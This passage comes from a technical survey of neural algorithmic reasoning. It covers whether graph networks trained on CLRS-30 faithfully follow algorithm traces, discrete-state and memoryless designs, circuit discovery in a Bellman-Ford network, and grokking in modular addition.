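Networks trained on traces predicted the early states well and the later ones badly. Their attention resembled the compiled pattern slightly at first and then diverged. The predicted traces contained errors even for breadth-first search, where nearly all the final answers were correct. Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between faithfulness and accuracy across training runs. They give scatter plots but no correlation coefficient, so it's hard to say how weak the relationship is.

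A network that scores low on either measure could still be tracking the right information. It might hold the right values in a form that the trace decoder can't read, as Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest for breadth-first search. The attention measure also relies on the trained network dividing the work as the compiled one does. Most of their trained Bellman-Ford networks lacked the extra route for edge weights, so they may have had to add up distances elsewhere, perhaps in the decoder. Adding the route raised average accuracy from 86.6% to 90.7% but hardly changed the best run.

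A network may predict an algorithm's trace well but make little use of it in producing the answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova looked at the pointers that a trace-trained network produced after each pass on insertion sort. The pointers settled gradually, in roughly the algorithm's order, but the network had trouble relating them to the pointers in its final output. It may have learned to predict the trace as a separate task, with its own decoder, instead of as a way to sort.

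A network can also match an algorithm's traces on small graphs and still fail on large ones. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such failure, a "flood" in the state that the network carries from step to step.

### A shortcut or another valid algorithm?

A network that departs from the trace may have found a better method. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, trained without traces, had nearly all of its final pointers in place after the first few passes on insertion sort. Its accuracy also stayed between 89.7% and 91.1% whether the number of passes matched insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort or heapsort, so it evidently wasn't imitating any of them.

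A simple parallel sorting method would behave like this. It compares every number with all the others at once and sets a pointer from each number to the largest one smaller than itself. In the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the 4 gets a pointer to the 3. This takes one round for a list of any length and is exact if no two numbers are equal. Nobody has shown that the network does this, but a network that did would score badly on insertion sort's trace while sorting perfectly. Veličković and colleagues acknowledged that a trace specifies only one way of solving a problem, and that networks trained on traces usually deviate from the target algorithm in subtle ways.

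Some tasks also have more than one right answer. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that CLRS-30 accepts only one solution, which depends on the order of the nodes. If depth-first search on the four-node graph starts at S and always takes the alphabetically first unvisited neighbour, it goes to A, then B, then back to A and on to C. If it takes the last neighbour first, it goes from S to B to A to C. Both are valid depth-first searches, but they give A and B different predecessors, and only the first would get full marks. So when accuracy is 11.8%, some of the 88.2% of pointers marked wrong may still follow the rules of depth-first search. The networks are unlikely to have switched entirely to another valid order, though, because they scored about 99% in the benchmark's order at the sizes they had trained on.

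Ambiguity can't explain the errors on Bellman-Ford. The benchmark draws edge weights at random from a continuous range, so two routes almost never tie and there is only one correct set of pointers. Any exact shortest-path algorithm would score essentially 100%, whatever its steps. Saldyt and Kambhampati's best network scored 92.7%, so it was not reliably running any exact algorithm. Their best breadth-first network without traces made no errors on the test. A different exact algorithm would do the same, but so would a shortcut that happened to suit the test graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cite work by Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues in which almost perfect networks depended on how the test data had been generated.

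Matching an algorithm's trace is also weak evidence that a network follows that algorithm if another algorithm has a similar trace. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, compared the predecessors that different algorithms record at each step. Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford agreed on 75% of them, while depth-first search agreed with each on about 30%. A network could therefore match three quarters of Bellman-Ford's predecessors while ignoring edge weights.

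Yu and colleagues examined FloydNet's layers on the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and found that the intermediate states lined up with those of the standard algorithm. They concluded that the network may well be updating a running solution, but that the match doesn't establish that it follows the algorithm faithfully. Showing that the answer depends on those states would take an intervention, such as copying an intermediate value from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

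### Are parallel algorithms easier to learn?

Saldyt and Kambhampati explain their results mainly by arguing that training by gradient descent works best for shallow, parallel algorithms. They state this in terms of NC, the class of problems that many processors working together can solve in very few steps, with the number of steps growing no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size.

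Finding which nodes a source can reach can be done quickly in parallel (the problem is in NC). Each round can join pairs of known routes, doubling their length, so twenty rounds cover routes of more than a million edges. Depth-first search in a prescribed order appears to have no such speed-up. If it did, so would every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt.

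The comparison between the two searches supports the hypothesis, as does the tendency of networks trained without traces to work in parallel. But Saldyt and Kambhampati tested only one sequential algorithm, depth-first search, which also needs a stack and depends on the order of the nodes at every step. Their altered traces changed the network's training data, but the task still required both the stack and the node order.

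Membership of NC also doesn't predict the original CLRS-30 scores well. The message-passing GNN that got 6.5% on depth-first search did even worse on bubble sort (5.3%), simple string matching (3.9%) and quickselect (1.4%), which finds the item at a given rank in a list, although sorting, matching and selection all have fast parallel solutions. The evidence that sequential traces caused these low scores is mixed. Sorting improved greatly once Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the traces, but sequential traces did little damage to breadth-first search in Saldyt and Kambhampati's own control.

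The strongest evidence against a general barrier is that other networks have learned depth-first search. Huang and colleagues raised the score on this task from about 60% to nearly 100% with traces, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report that Bevilacqua and colleagues had already achieved a perfect score. Without traces, one of Mohsenvand's networks got every pointer right on graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. It carries only yes-or-no comparisons from one step to the next, so small numerical errors can't build up.

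Mohsenvand also proved that, unless NC contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, the sequential nature of depth-first search limits how quickly his network can produce an answer. Each pass of the network is a computation in NC, so a number of passes that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the graph's size can't be enough for every graph. This limit doesn't prevent training from finding the right weights.

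Depth may explain much of the difference between the searches. On the benchmark's 64-node test graphs, the correct Bellman-Ford routes are at most seven edges long, so a network needs only a few reliable rounds. Depth-first search makes a long chain of decisions, each dependent on the earlier ones. Mohsenvand measured the effect in a network that carries real numbers from step to step. At the depths the network had trained on, the correct predecessor scored about 15 higher than the highest-scoring wrong candidate. Deeper in the search, this margin shrank to between −0.6 and 4.4, where a negative margin means a wrong answer.

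If depth is the problem, networks that learn parallel algorithms should also fail when the routes are long enough, and some do. Mohsenvand tested trained Bellman-Ford networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of which was 63 roads from the source. Three networks that carry real numbers found 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 predecessors. All their errors were on towns at least 27 roads from the source, and no route in the training graphs could have been longer than 15 roads. Three networks that pass along comparisons found every predecessor. They extended their routes by one road per pass, much as Bellman-Ford does, although they had never trained on its trace. However, Mohsenvand had built the rule for adding up and comparing routes into these networks.

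Saldyt and Kambhampati offer two further explanations. One, the scalar bottleneck hypothesis, is that exact algorithms depend on a few individual numbers, such as one distance per node, while training tends to spread information across many. This fits the instability of their compiled networks, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't fully explain why breadth-first search is so much easier than depth-first search. Precision does seem to matter for depth-first search. Mohsenvand's network was exact at 128 nodes when it compared the nodes' positions directly, but only at 64 when it received them as learned codes.

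The other explanation is that faithful solutions are rare among the sets of weights that do well in training. This would explain why none of the 1,024 small networks learned Bellman-Ford exactly, but not why some algorithms are harder to learn than others. It also suggests that designers should rule out more of the unfaithful solutions in advance. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) examines how much of an algorithm they have to build into a network before it executes the algorithm reliably.

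## What makes a graph network keep to the intended steps?

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos first tested how early an ordinary trace-trained network can produce its answer. They trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort, using lists of 16 numbers. The decoder for the final answer normally runs once, after the last pass, but they ran it after every pass and counted how many of 64 lists came out fully sorted.

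Of the 64 lists, 5 came out sorted at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort can't finish that early on most lists, because it doesn't reach the last number until the end, and that number is rarely in the right place already. The algorithm finished 5 of these lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

The training record is consistent with this. Over 1,000 training steps, the error in the final answers fell quickly while the error in the predicted trace hardly changed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and interpret it as shortcut learning, though a longer run might have reduced the trace error.

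They caution that the early answers don't show which other method the network uses. The decoder was run at steps where it normally isn't, and the network still went through all its passes. The parallel sorting method described earlier would fit the results, but so would other methods.

### A chain, six states and a global node

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network with much less freedom. Its nodes form a chain, with one node per position in the list, so a number can move only one place per step. In the earlier example, the list reads 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 after two insertions, and the 3 is next to be inserted. Insertion sort compares the 3 with the number on its left, swaps them if that number is larger, and repeats until the number on its left is no longer larger.

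Each node has one of six states, which mark its role. The number being inserted has state k, the number to its left has state i, and j marks the position where the insertion began. The state "j and k" marks the start of an insertion, "next j" marks the position whose turn comes next, and the sixth state is for nodes with no role.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
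|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 5 (i) | 3 (j and k) | 1 (next j) |
| After step 1 | 2 | 4 (i) | 3 (k) | 5 (j) | 1 (next j) |
| After step 2 | 2 (i) | 3 (k) | 4 | 5 (j) | 1 (next j) |
| After step 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (i) | 1 (j and k) |

Separate mechanisms move the numbers and update the states. For each link, in each direction, the network receives a comparison bit, which is 1 if the sender's number is larger than the receiver's. A small MLP takes this bit and the two nodes' states and produces a gate $g$, which the trained network rounds to 0 or 1. The new number at node $v$ is

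$$s_v^{(t+1)} = \sum_{m} g_{mv}^{(t)}\, s_m^{(t)} + \Big(1 - \sum_{m} g_{mv}^{(t)}\Big)\, s_v^{(t)}$$

where $m$ runs over the neighbours of $v$. In step 1, the gates between positions 3 and 4 open in both directions, so the 5 and the 3 change places. All other gates stay shut and leave their numbers alone. The network only ever copies numbers, so small numerical errors can't build up.

Neighbouring nodes exchange messages to update their states, and the network converts each node's result into a four-bit code for its next state. Only this code and the numbers in the list pass to the next step, so the network has nowhere to store a finished answer while appearing to follow the algorithm's steps.

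Messages between neighbours aren't enough for step 3. The insertion ends because the 2 at position 1 isn't larger than the 3 at position 2, and position 5 has to change state immediately. A global node therefore uses attention to gather information from every link and sends a summary to every position. During training, an extra label indicates whether the current insertion continues or ends.

The network trained only on lists of 16 numbers, with the correct current state supplied at every step. In testing, it had to work from its own predictions. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and every intermediate state matched insertion sort's. This match is stronger evidence that the network follows the algorithm's steps than an accurate trace from a standard network would be, because this network can't bypass its predicted states when computing the next step.

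Without the extra label for the global node, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. It still received every comparison bit, and the labels for the states still depended on when each insertion ended, but the network didn't learn to use this information. Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed only this label, so their experiment doesn't show whether the chain, the comparison bits and the six states are each necessary.

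Success at length 128 also doesn't guarantee success at every length. The global node takes a weighted average over all the links, and longer lists have more of them. Suppose the two links that matter (one in each direction) score 10 higher than every other link. They get 99.4% of the attention in a list of 128 numbers, but only about 18% in a list of 100,000.

### Checking every transition

The insertion-sort network adapts an earlier design for graph algorithms from *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024). That design also restricts nodes and edges to a fixed set of states, but it uses hard attention, in which each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. It keeps edge weights and distances in a separate channel and uses them only to break ties between neighbours whose states have equal priority.

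The network can keep such a number, add one to it, or push it to a neighbouring node or edge. On the earlier four-node graph, pushing B's distance of 1 onto the edge B–A, which has weight 2, gives 3. Pushing that 3 on to A gives A its correct distance. The network has to learn when to push a number but not how to add.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network on the traces of six algorithms, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. It made no errors on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes in any of five runs. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, the better of two standard networks found the right predecessor for 98.5% of nodes, but got every node right in 0.0% of graphs. On depth-first search, the better standard network found 23.1% of predecessors. Without its restriction to discrete states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's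 network did no better than the standard ones.

Discrete states also allow an exhaustive check, because a node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and both come from a finite list. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked that every possible transition in their trained networks was correct and that attention always picked the neighbour that the algorithm would. A network that passes these checks carries out the algorithm correctly on a graph of any size, which test scores cannot establish.

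This guarantee depends on a lot of information supplied by hand. The reference algorithm's trace defines the states, and its length fixes the number of passes. The designers chose the tie-breaking rule and the three operations on numbers. Hard attention also prevents a node from averaging its neighbours' values in a single step, so the network can't reproduce some of the CLRS-30 algorithms step for step.

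The design did much worse when trained without traces. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested only breadth-first search in this setting, and no network reached a perfect validation score. Mohsenvand gives the design's accuracy as 79% of nodes on 64-node graphs. Networks with $k$ node states tended to use them to number the layers of nodes around the source, and their updates went wrong beyond layer $k$. Two node states and two edge states are enough for a correct search, so the extra states allowed a shortcut that worked only to a limited depth. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova conclude that a network should have as few states as it can work with.

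### Removing carried-over memory

A milder constraint leaves the states as they are and removes the network's memory. In the standard design, each pass receives the previous pass's predicted state and hidden values. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, pointed out that the trace contains everything an algorithm needs for its next step. They stopped passing on the hidden values, so each pass had only the input and the predicted state. This change requires no knowledge of the particular algorithm beyond a complete trace.

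Accuracy on 64-node inputs improved on 23 of the 30 tasks. In another version, a learned gate lets some of the hidden values through, and a penalty during training pushes the gate to close.

| Task | With memory | Without memory | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
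| Average of all 30 | 73% | 79% | 83% |

Bohde and colleagues attribute the losses to early training, when the predicted states are still poor and, without memory, each pass builds on the errors of the one before. The gate lets the network use memory until the predictions improve, and the gated network beat the original on all 30 tasks. On depth-first search, though, the network with no memory did much better than the gated one. These scores are for final answers, so they don't show how closely the networks followed the traces.

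*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* tested how memory affects the steps a network takes in breadth-first search, where the trace records the nodes reached so far. Six of 23 networks with memory reproduced every state on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on a long chain of densely connected clusters. They followed the search exactly for several steps, then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have reached them. One network had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17, when the search was still near the start of the chain.

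The training graphs did little to prevent this. In 99% of them, every node was within five edges of the source, so training included almost no longer searches. Resetting the hidden values to zero every four steps fixed five of the six networks, which suggests the fault was in the memory. None of 23 networks trained without memory failed on these chains.

But the networks without memory still found only 69% of predecessors on large, dense graphs where every node was close to the source. An input giving each node's number of neighbours, which was rarely high in training, triggered the errors. Removing this input fixed both problems even in networks with memory, and so did adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. On this task, better training data helped more than the constraint on memory.

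### Changing the algorithm or its timing

Designers can also keep the network and choose an algorithm that suits it better. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) point out in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* that every node in a GNN updates on every pass. If the algorithm works on one item at a time, all the other nodes have to learn to keep their values unchanged.

They replaced bubble sort, for example, with a method that compares many neighbouring pairs at once. It handles positions 1–2 and 3–4 in one round, positions 2–3 and 4–5 in the next, and keeps alternating. The list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] becomes [2, 5, 3, 4, 1], then [2, 3, 5, 1, 4], then [2, 3, 1, 5, 4], then [2, 1, 3, 4, 5] and finally [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. That takes five rounds, while insertion sort makes ten comparisons one after another on the same list.

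The table gives the range of scores across four kinds of network at the usual CLRS-30 sizes.

| Task | Sequential algorithm | Parallel algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a sorted list | 3.4–79.8% | 100% |
| Sorting | 28.6–57.5% | 34.3–77.8% |
| Strongly connected components | 26.2–35.1% | 41.1–82.3% |

Every network did better on the parallel version of every task. The gains in sorting are uncertain because each network was run only three times and the scores varied widely. Engelmayer and colleagues also found that the share of nodes doing useful work was only loosely related to accuracy. Parallel sorting, for example, keeps all the nodes busy but brought the smallest gains overall. Someone still has to know a parallel algorithm and write out its trace, and the network can depart from that trace.

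In *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* (2023), Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues instead tried to make idle updates harmless. If a node updates its state by taking a maximum or minimum rather than a sum, receiving the same message a second time changes nothing. They also designed the messages so that a node can send one early and another after its value changes, with the same result as if it had waited.

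Bellman-Ford has both properties. On the four-node graph, A first sends C a distance of 5 and later one of 4. C ends up with the smaller distance, 4, as it would if A had sent only the 4.

On CLRS-30, networks with both properties did best overall, followed by those that only took maximums, then those that added messages. The best version had the second property only approximately, because it used a smooth approximation for its messages in place of the exact operation, which is hard to train. Dudzik and colleagues also allowed it an optional extra layer on each task, which may explain some of its lead. The design builds in general rules for combining information, not the steps of a particular algorithm. It lets many update orders give the same result, which suits Bellman-Ford better than depth-first search, where the answer depends on the order of visits.

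### How much of the algorithm did the designers build in?

An obvious objection is that the perfect scores mainly measure how much of insertion sort the designers built in before training. In the insertion-sort network, the MLP that controls the gates receives two states, each with six possible values, and one comparison bit, so it has at most 72 different inputs. It needs to swap two numbers only when they are the pair being compared and the left one is larger. Anyone who can define the six states could write down that rule, and the trace shows the right outcome in every case that comes up.

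Mylonas and Spyropoulos accept much of this. They list the chain, the comparison bits and the states as problem-specific knowledge, and describe a trade-off between reliable execution and how much of the solution someone has to supply.

The designers fixed the form of the transition rule, but the network still had to learn the weights from data. The same insertion-sort architecture scored either 0% or 100% depending on a single training label, so the architecture alone can't explain the success. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained one network to carry out all six of their algorithms perfectly. The traces gave the correct states and numbers at each step, but did not label which neighbour the network should attend to or which operation it should apply.

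This reply answers the charge that the networks learned nothing, but it shows only that gradient descent can find an exact transition rule when there are few possible rules and every step has a label. That is little evidence that a network would arrive at insertion sort from examples of sorted lists, and the label that got the insertion-sort network to work also added human knowledge. The method of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues, which trains on an algorithm's instructions, relies on human knowledge even more, because its designers also decide in advance which bits stay at a node and which go to its neighbours.

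### Exact rules without traces

The strongest reply to the objection is Mohsenvand's network, which trains on final answers alone. Like Yu and colleagues' FloydNet, it keeps a state for every pair of items and updates that state through each possible third item. In its strictest form, it counts how many third items pass certain learned tests and keeps only the yes-or-no results of comparing these counts. Each pass rebuilds the state from the input and these bits. The bits play a similar role to the six states of the insertion-sort network, but training determines what they mean.

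One of Mohsenvand's experiments shows why hard comparisons matter. Networks trained on sets of at most 16 items had to pick the item with the highest priority. A version trained with soft counts fell to 42% accuracy on sets of 4,096. Switching to exact counts without changing the weights raised its accuracy to at least 99.96%, so the network had learned the right comparison and the soft counting had caused the errors. The insertion-sort network's global node could have a similar problem on very long lists.

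This design also allows exhaustive checks. In another task, a language model read a list of statements about family relationships, and the network had to work out whether one person was another's ancestor. Finite checks on the weights proved that all 23 trained layers that had learned the task were correct for any number of statements. The proof assumes that the language model reads each statement correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks have a similar guarantee, but they needed traces to get it.

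The network still has some built-in structure, since updating pairs through a third item resembles a step of the Floyd-Warshall algorithm. On many CLRS-30 tasks, Mohsenvand used a looser version that still carries real numbers from pass to pass. The network also needs a lot of computation because a graph of 1,600 nodes has about four billion combinations of three nodes to process on every pass. Without an algorithm's trace to train on, nobody chooses which algorithm the network learns. The checks can prove that its rule gives correct answers, but not that it follows the steps a designer intended.

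Mohsenvand also partly automated the choice of training data. Small random graphs rarely contain the difficult cases for finding strongly connected components. He had several saved versions of a network answer questions about small graphs, changed the graphs one edge at a time, and kept those on which the versions disagreed. Adding these graphs to the training set raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%, close to the 98.2% he got with graphs designed by hand.

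## What do the circuits inside small trained networks show?

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every transition in their networks because each node had only a few possible states. An ordinary network passes real numbers through thousands of weights, so its transitions can't all be listed and checked. Researchers instead look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is necessary and sufficient for a given behaviour, and try to work out which algorithm it carries out. This is called mechanistic interpretability.

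### Finding and testing a circuit

The direct way to test whether a connection between two neurons matters is to cut it and see how the output changes. But this takes a separate run for every connection, and the shortest-path GNN that He and colleagues studied in *MINAR* has 18,240 connections.

They therefore estimated the effects of all the cuts together. They ran the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges. In the copy, every edge weight is 0 and the starting distances are swapped, so the source starts at 1,000 (standing for infinity) and all other nodes at 0. The score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

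$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron $i$'s outputs on the normal and corrupted graphs. The other factor is the rate at which the gap $\mathcal{L}$ between the two final answers changes with neuron $j$. If neuron $i$'s output goes from 3 to 5 and the rate is 0.2, the connection scores 0.4. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network score all 18,240 connections. Because the rate may change between 3 and 5, a slower version averages it over 20 points between the two inputs.

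The method then averages the scores over nodes and graphs. High-scoring connections don't necessarily join up, so the method takes the highest-scoring one, finds the highest-scoring complete path from input to output that includes it, and adds that path to the circuit. It repeats this with the next-highest-scoring connection that isn't yet in the circuit.

The circuit then has to do about as well as the full network when everything else is removed, and the rest of the network has to fail without it.

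### Ten weights that carry out Bellman-Ford

He and colleagues used Nerem and colleagues' training set-up, with two rounds, a built-in minimum, a few small graphs and a penalty on the sizes of the weights. They found a circuit of ten weights, the smallest number that Nerem and colleagues' theorem allows. In each round, one weight reads a neighbour's distance, one reads the edge weight, and three carry the result through the remaining layers.

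On 300 test graphs, most of them much larger than the training graphs, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, against 0.0578 for the full network. These figures are sums of the relative errors at all nodes within two edges of the source, so the error at each node was very small. Without the circuit, the error was 21,870, partly because the measure divides the correct distance by the network's output and so becomes very large when the output is close to zero. Training from four other random starting points produced circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

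This network was an easy case, because the penalty had already removed most of the unnecessary weights. Ranking the connections by weight size alone found the same ten.

In other networks, passing both tests may prove less. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that several different circuits could each reproduce a small network's behaviour without error. The result can also depend on how researchers remove neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their values with those from other inputs, even for the same neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that neuron-level circuits in language models are specific to a task but vary between examples of the same task. The Bellman-Ford circuit is more convincing because a theorem describes what the smallest accurate network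 must compute.

Circuits can also reveal how a network makes up for a missing part. In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes didn't count among their own neighbours, so the built-in minimum left out a node's old distance. The network learned to make that comparison itself, using the ReLU:

$$\min(x, y) = x - \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

If the distance through a neighbour is $x = 5$ and the node's old distance is $y = 3$, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. If the values are swapped, it gives 3 − 0 = 3. The trained weights on $x$ and $y$ were not exact opposites (0.5905 and −0.6102), so the correction started only when $x$ was about 3% larger than $y$. The whole circuit had 17 weights.

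### A shortcut that the test set missed

He and colleagues also trained a GNN to find shortest distances and, at the same time, to say which nodes the source can reach within two edges. The second task needs only a breadth-first search, which ignores edge weights. As mentioned earlier, the network used distances instead. The circuit shows the exact rule:

$$\text{output} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,s$$

Here $s$ is the network's internal signal for a node's distance, and a positive output means "reachable". The output is zero when $s = 2.6463 / 0.2927 \approx 9.04$, so the network classifies a node as reachable if its signal is below 9.04. This usually works because nodes that the search hasn't reached still have a value based on the starting number of 1,000.

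The rule fails for any reachable node whose signal is above 9.04. This threshold is in the signal's own units, which may differ from those of the edge weights. If the units were the same, a node at the end of two edges of weight 5 would have a signal of 10 and an output of −0.28, so the network would wrongly classify it as unreachable.

The network made no reachability errors on the test graphs, so evidently none of their reachable nodes had a signal above the threshold. Multiplying all the edge weights by a large number would be a better test, because it changes every distance without changing which nodes are reachable, but that test is much easier to think of after seeing the formula.

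The circuit contained 11 of the network's 18,432 connections. On its own, it correctly predicted reachability for 98.3% of nodes. When He and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same as calling every node reachable. This is because without the distance signal, only the positive constant in the formula is left, so the network predicts that every node is reachable.

### Shared circuits across seven tasks

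He and colleagues then trained a single GNN on seven graph tasks from CLRS-30 and looked for a circuit for each. Each circuit used less than 1% of the 99,712 connections in the shared part of the network. The circuits for Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm (which finds minimum spanning trees) overlapped heavily, and all three algorithms use edge weights. The circuits for depth-first search and for finding the nodes or edges whose removal would split a graph also overlapped heavily, and textbook methods for finding those nodes and edges use depth-first search. These overlaps may help explain why training on related tasks together can improve performance on each.

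Shared connections don't show that the network uses the textbook algorithms. On 80-node graphs, it scored 97% at finding the nodes whose removal would split the graph but only 36% on depth-first search, so it probably doesn't find those nodes by first running an accurate search. In addition, the main score for these circuits measured how well each one reproduced the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

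### Addition on a circle

The best-studied circuits come from networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks of this kind can fit every training example early on, answer new examples poorly for a long time, and then answer almost all of them correctly. They called this delayed jump "grokking".

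In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

The network places each number on a circle and stores its position as a cosine and a sine. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network then combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

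$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

This gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the matching formula for the sine gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and this position, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

With one circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong answer (1 against 0.998 modulo 113). The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers have different spacings, or frequencies. At frequency 5 on the 12-hour clock, each step covers 150° instead of 30°. The table gives the scores for 8 + 6.

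| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Adding the second frequency widens the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.13 to 1.00. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its performance clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its test error by 70%. Replacing the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons in its MLP with simple trigonometric formulas left accuracy unchanged.

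The obvious algorithm for this task is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network learned a different method that works on the whole range of inputs. It would be effective but unfaithful to the obvious algorithm, and this does no harm. But the network has a separate input token for each of the 113 numbers, so we can't tell from it whether the method would work on larger numbers.

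*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that grokked addition from pictures of the numbers, so the method isn't specific to transformers that read numbers as tokens.

### How a rule replaces memorised answers

Nanda and colleagues then measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at different points in training. For the first 1,400 epochs, it memorised the training examples and made no use of the frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the circular method gradually took over on the training examples, but performance on new examples hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers.

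Why would a network replace memorised answers that are already perfect on its training set? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an explanation based on weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. Even when every training answer is right, the prediction error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, but more confidence takes larger weights. Training therefore favours the more *efficient* circuit, which reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches later.

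A memorising circuit has to store something for each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit's efficiency stays the same. Below some critical training set size, memorising should therefore be more efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed the effect of training set size on efficiency by measuring networks that memorise and networks that generalise. They produced the memorising networks by training on random answers, which can only be memorised.

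They also predicted that a network could go back to memorising. They trained networks on all the sums modulo 113 until the networks got every one right, then continued training on only some of the sums. Below a certain number of sums, accuracy on those left out fell sharply to near zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold. The general rule still fitted every remaining example, but memorising them had become more efficient.

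A third experiment used training sets slightly above the estimated critical size, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In at least 6 of 200 runs, accuracy rose late and stopped partway, at 83% in one case. This result was consistent with the theory but didn't follow from it.

These predictions are good evidence for the theory when networks are trained with weight decay. But networks can also grok without it, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits in a similar way. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points to a case that is harder for the theory to explain. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and found that the weights grew during the switch to the general rule. The surveys cited in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) conclude that several mechanisms can operate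 together. The switch is also not always permanent. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports networks whose accuracy on new examples collapsed again late in training.

### Pruning a circuit that already works

The Bellman-Ford network in *MINAR* didn't grok, since its test error fell at almost the same time as its training error, within about 1,000 epochs. But the ten weights of the final circuit didn't work by themselves until about epoch 3,000. The circuit needed 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and 31 at epoch 2,000. Its test error was 0.0578 at epoch 1,000 and fell only to 0.0545 as the circuit shrank.

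The connections that disappeared had been part of a working general method. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, the final phase of training removed memorised answers, which raised accuracy. He and colleagues also contrast their finding with work by Victoria Li and colleagues, in which training removed leftover circuits that had memorised examples or followed rules of limited use. The Bellman-Ford network was less likely to start by memorising, because its designers had supplied so much of the algorithm.

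Learning a rule and compressing it were also separate in another task, bracket matching. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network that had grokked this task and kept its accuracy when training continued without weight decay, so weight decay was only compressing a rule the network already had. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), however, networks that learned addition modulo 31 concentrated the computation in fewer neurons while the general rule was forming, not afterwards.

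Test accuracy therefore doesn't show when a circuit has reached its simplest form. He and colleagues point out that this matters for compressing a network or using it to train a smaller one, because further training may make the circuit much smaller without visibly improving accuracy.

### The Clock and the Pizza

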